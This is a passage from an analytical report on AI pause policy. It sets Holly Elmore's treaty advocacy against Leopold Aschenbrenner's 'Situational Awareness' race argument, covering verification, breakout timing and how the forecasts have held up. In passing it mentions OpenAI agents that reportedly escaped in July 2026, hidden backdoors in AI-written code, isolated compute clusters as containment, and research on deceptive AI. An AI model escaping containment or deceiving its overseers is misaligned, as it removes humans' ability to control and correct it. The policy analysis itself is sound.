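The bluntest case against any such treaty comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They write that China favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat". American courts would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Party would see to it that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. (Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the related claim that any deal would be unstable.)

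They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.

The example is about how people use a model, but the pause treaty restricts how companies train one. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, in one place or closely connected, and the power to run them. Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody can inspect or cap computing time either, citing smugglers and Chinese customers who rent restricted chips through the cloud. But they want the United States to deny China chips, which also depends on knowing where the chips go. If smuggling defeats a treaty, it also does a lot of damage to export controls, and a treaty would at least put inspectors inside China.

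Their claim that China gains from a general slowdown can also support a pause. Astral Codex Ten uses the same premise to argue that China has more reason than America to accept one. A country that expects to lose a race does better if the race stops, and it might keep a treaty for that reason alone. It would still be tempted to cheat if it thought it could get ahead unnoticed.

Their historical example, Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles, is harder to answer because other countries knew about it and did nothing. The verification Elmore wants would help detect violations, but inspectors can only report them. Governments would have to agree beforehand on a response, such as sanctions, a cut in chip supplies or an end to the pause, and then be willing to carry it out.

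They would also need time to act. On The Inside View, Elmore argued for pausing well short of the danger, so that someone who broke the pause would still have a long way to go before building anything catastrophic. An early treaty can therefore survive some cheating, but the enforcers of a late one would have to catch almost all of it. AI has become far more capable since she said this in early 2024, and much of that margin is gone.

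## How does Elmore's position stand against Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"?

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual job a person can. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay on where the technology was heading. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) recommended it as a synthesis of what people in Silicon Valley were saying, but warned that much of it was speculation. In the essay, Aschenbrenner argues for racing much more fully than politicians usually do, and he shares much of Elmore's alarm.

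A limited search found no direct reply from Elmore to "Situational Awareness", so the comparison below is this report's own. It sets Aschenbrenner's arguments beside what she has said elsewhere.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues from trend lines. He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and that better algorithms add about another half. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. His own forecast for the four years to the end of 2027 is higher, at about 100,000, but the difference is only one more year of growth at this rate. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's job by then. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in algorithms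 in a year or less. He calls this the intelligence explosion and expects it to produce superintelligence by 2030.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. He uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. If superintelligence compresses a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give a similar advantage. He thinks it might even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons first, by finding submarines and building thousands of interceptors for every missile. The Gulf War is weak evidence for that claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear deterrent can work even if only a few warheads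 get through.

Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building its own data centres and stealing American AI technology. He thought Huawei's chips were good enough, even with two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, because making the chips is a small part of what a data centre costs. Electricity would be the tighter limit, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had better algorithms, which might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he considered the labs' security so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished model.

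The chapter *Superalignment* deals with loss of control. Companies train today's models partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working when nobody can judge the answer. For example, a human rater could not tell whether a million lines of code in a language the AI had invented contained a hidden back door. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could solve the problem by aligning models somewhat more capable than people, then using millions of them to help align the next ones. But researchers might need to pause at critical moments, perhaps for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He argues for keeping a large lead as a margin of safety, because a country could pause that long if it were two years ahead but not if it were only two months ahead.

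Aschenbrenner doesn't trust start-ups with such decisions. In *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will draw the leading labs into a national effort, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments took the danger seriously, both would also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good. Either could break the agreement by secretly restarting, and win. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would then give up its project in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

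### Can a lead buy enough safety?

Aschenbrenner does not name Elmore, but he rejects her policy. In *Parting Thoughts*, he counts people calling for an indefinite pause among the "doomers". He calls the doomers' proposals "naive and unworkable" and says they ignore the authoritarian threat. The charge about authoritarianism has some force against Elmore, who did not compare the US and China when an interviewer pressed her on it in 2024.

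Elmore and Aschenbrenner are closer in their views of the AI companies. Aschenbrenner writes that no lab has shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, which is similar to Elmore's view. He concludes that the government should take charge of AI development, while she wants it to stop.

Their main disagreement is about time. Suppose that researchers need an extra time *T* to make superintelligence safe, and that the American lead is *ℓ*. If the United States must never fall behind, it can take the time it needs only if

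*T* ≤ *ℓ*.

A two-year lead would easily cover a six-month delay, but Elmore allows that fifty years might pass without progress, and no lead would cover that. Recent estimates of the actual lead range from several months to two years, so Aschenbrenner's plan could fail even if the delay is only a year.

The blog post *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* calls the difficulty of alignment "a key crux" for both sides. Its author would change many conclusions if as optimistic about alignment as Aschenbrenner, and thinks Aschenbrenner would change his if he were sceptical enough. That seems right, because someone who expects alignment to take decades would consider winning the race nearly as bad as losing it.

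Aschenbrenner is not very confident himself. In a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", and he wants further defences in case alignment fails, starting with a computing cluster cut off from the outside world. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, which is a poor sign for that kind of defence because they were not yet superintelligent. But his plan depends on finding such failures while they are still survivable, and OpenAI did pause its training afterwards. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal blog, concludes that research on deceptive behaviour by AI has also weakened his case for optimism.

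Even a sufficient lead helps only if the government is willing to use it to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay just as they hear that China has stolen the model. They might well refuse to delay, even if the report was wrong. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s many American officials feared a "missile gap" although the United States was ahead.

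Elmore objects to waiting on political grounds. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Aschenbrenner thanks in the essay, has argued that a pause would do more good later and that pausing early could use up the chance. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he meant unilateral pauses, which she said PauseAI does not advocate. In an undated comment on the same forum, she called the idea that society gets only one shot at a pause "asinine", arguing that the policy would become more popular as more people heard of it. She wrote that to get a pause at any time, "you have to start asking now".

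Elmore is probably right that a campaign has to start early, but the pause itself could still start late. If the United States pauses alone, each month of the pause shortens its lead by a month, and Aschenbrenner would rather use those months later, to study more dangerous systems. A joint pause doesn't shorten the lead, so his objection to pausing early is much weaker against the treaty Elmore campaigns for.

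### Does talk of a race help to cause it?

Aschenbrenner presents the race and the government project mainly as predictions. Critics answer that such predictions can help bring about what they predict. If the US government believes the country's survival depends on getting superintelligence first, it will speed up, giving China a reason to do the same.

A 2023 doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears gives this some historical support. Sears examined ten cases of possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that great powers tended not to cooperate when they saw the matter as one of national survival. Where they did cooperate, as on the ozone hole, the view of the problem as a common threat had prevailed. The causation could run the other way, because governments that already distrust each other are more likely to see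 a new technology as a weapon. Cooperation on ozone was also easier because countries didn't expect refrigerants to give them a military advantage.

Aschenbrenner may have made the US–China rivalry worse, but he did not start it. His essay did reach Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews, credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project later in 2024. But people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, and technology executives were making the race argument for their own reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". The investor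 Marc Andreessen used the fear of Chinese domination in an essay against safety regulation. American limits on chip exports to China came before both essays and the advertisement.

It is less clear that China is running the same race. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two countries have very different goals for AI, which makes it hard to call the contest a race. If so, the United States would give up less under Elmore's pause than the race argument assumes. Aschenbrenner would answer that China's goals will change. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, and thought rapid American progress would wake it. This is a weak reason for America to speed up, because on his own account the speed would help bring China into the race.

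Racing also creates a danger separate from loss of control. If superintelligence can disable a nuclear arsenal, a country about to fall behind has a reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. Aschenbrenner makes this point in a footnote, and calls the early incentives for first strikes "tremendous". A joint halt would remove much of that pressure for as long as both sides trusted it.

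### Would either side break out of a treaty?

The breakout argument also depends on timing. The treaty is safe if other countries can notice and stop a cheating country before it gains a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a country could gain that advantage within months of restarting its work, which would leave inspectors and governments very little time to act.

But *B* depends on where the parties stop. Aschenbrenner limits his claim to a tight race in "the early phase around superintelligence", when breakout would be quickest. Elmore wants to stop well before that phase, which makes *B* longer. Aschenbrenner's forecasts support her case, because he expected the largest training cluster to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, and nobody could hide that. That advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, however, and illicit research is much harder to detect than a data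 centre.

Aschenbrenner's alternative also has a breakout problem. China would have to give up its project in exchange for a promise from a country about to gain complete dominance over it, and nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. He expects China to accept because it would have no other option, but he also fears "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the American project.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as proof that leading first and negotiating afterwards works, but the history supports this less well than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the non-proliferation treaty together in the 1960s, when neither had won the arms race. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, its proposal for international control failed, partly because the Soviet Union would not renounce the weapon while the Americans still held theirs. This history is a reason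 to negotiate before anyone has superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner is right that an agreement would be hard to keep, and no treaty has frozen a technology this important while it was advancing so fast. But he gives the question little more than a paragraph and a footnote, which is weak support for ruling out the main alternative to his plan.

### How the forecasts have held up

The essay's technical forecasts have done better than its political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reaches the same conclusion, finding him more convincing on computing and energy than on what governments and coalitions would do. The intelligence explosion is now a practical worry inside the companies, and it partly prompted both the employees' letter and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

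Aschenbrenner also predicted that a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince Washington, and that the mood there would become sombre in 2026 or 2027. The OpenAI incident was close to what he described, and Bessent's warnings about China have the tone he expected. But the government has not taken over the labs, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be odd for a company about to be absorbed into a national project. Aschenbrenner gave 2027 or 2028 as the date, so the forecast could still come true. His expectation of tight security looks worse because, according to the scorecard, Washington has loosened export controls and approved commercial deals that conflict with it.

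Aschenbrenner's forecast about China is half right. Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier, as he said they could, but they have not outbuilt their rivals, since Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. They have relied instead on restricted American chips and on distillation, a route he did not list alongside theft and construction. That dependence gives the United States more bargaining power than he expected, which it could use either to lengthen its lead or to get a treaty.
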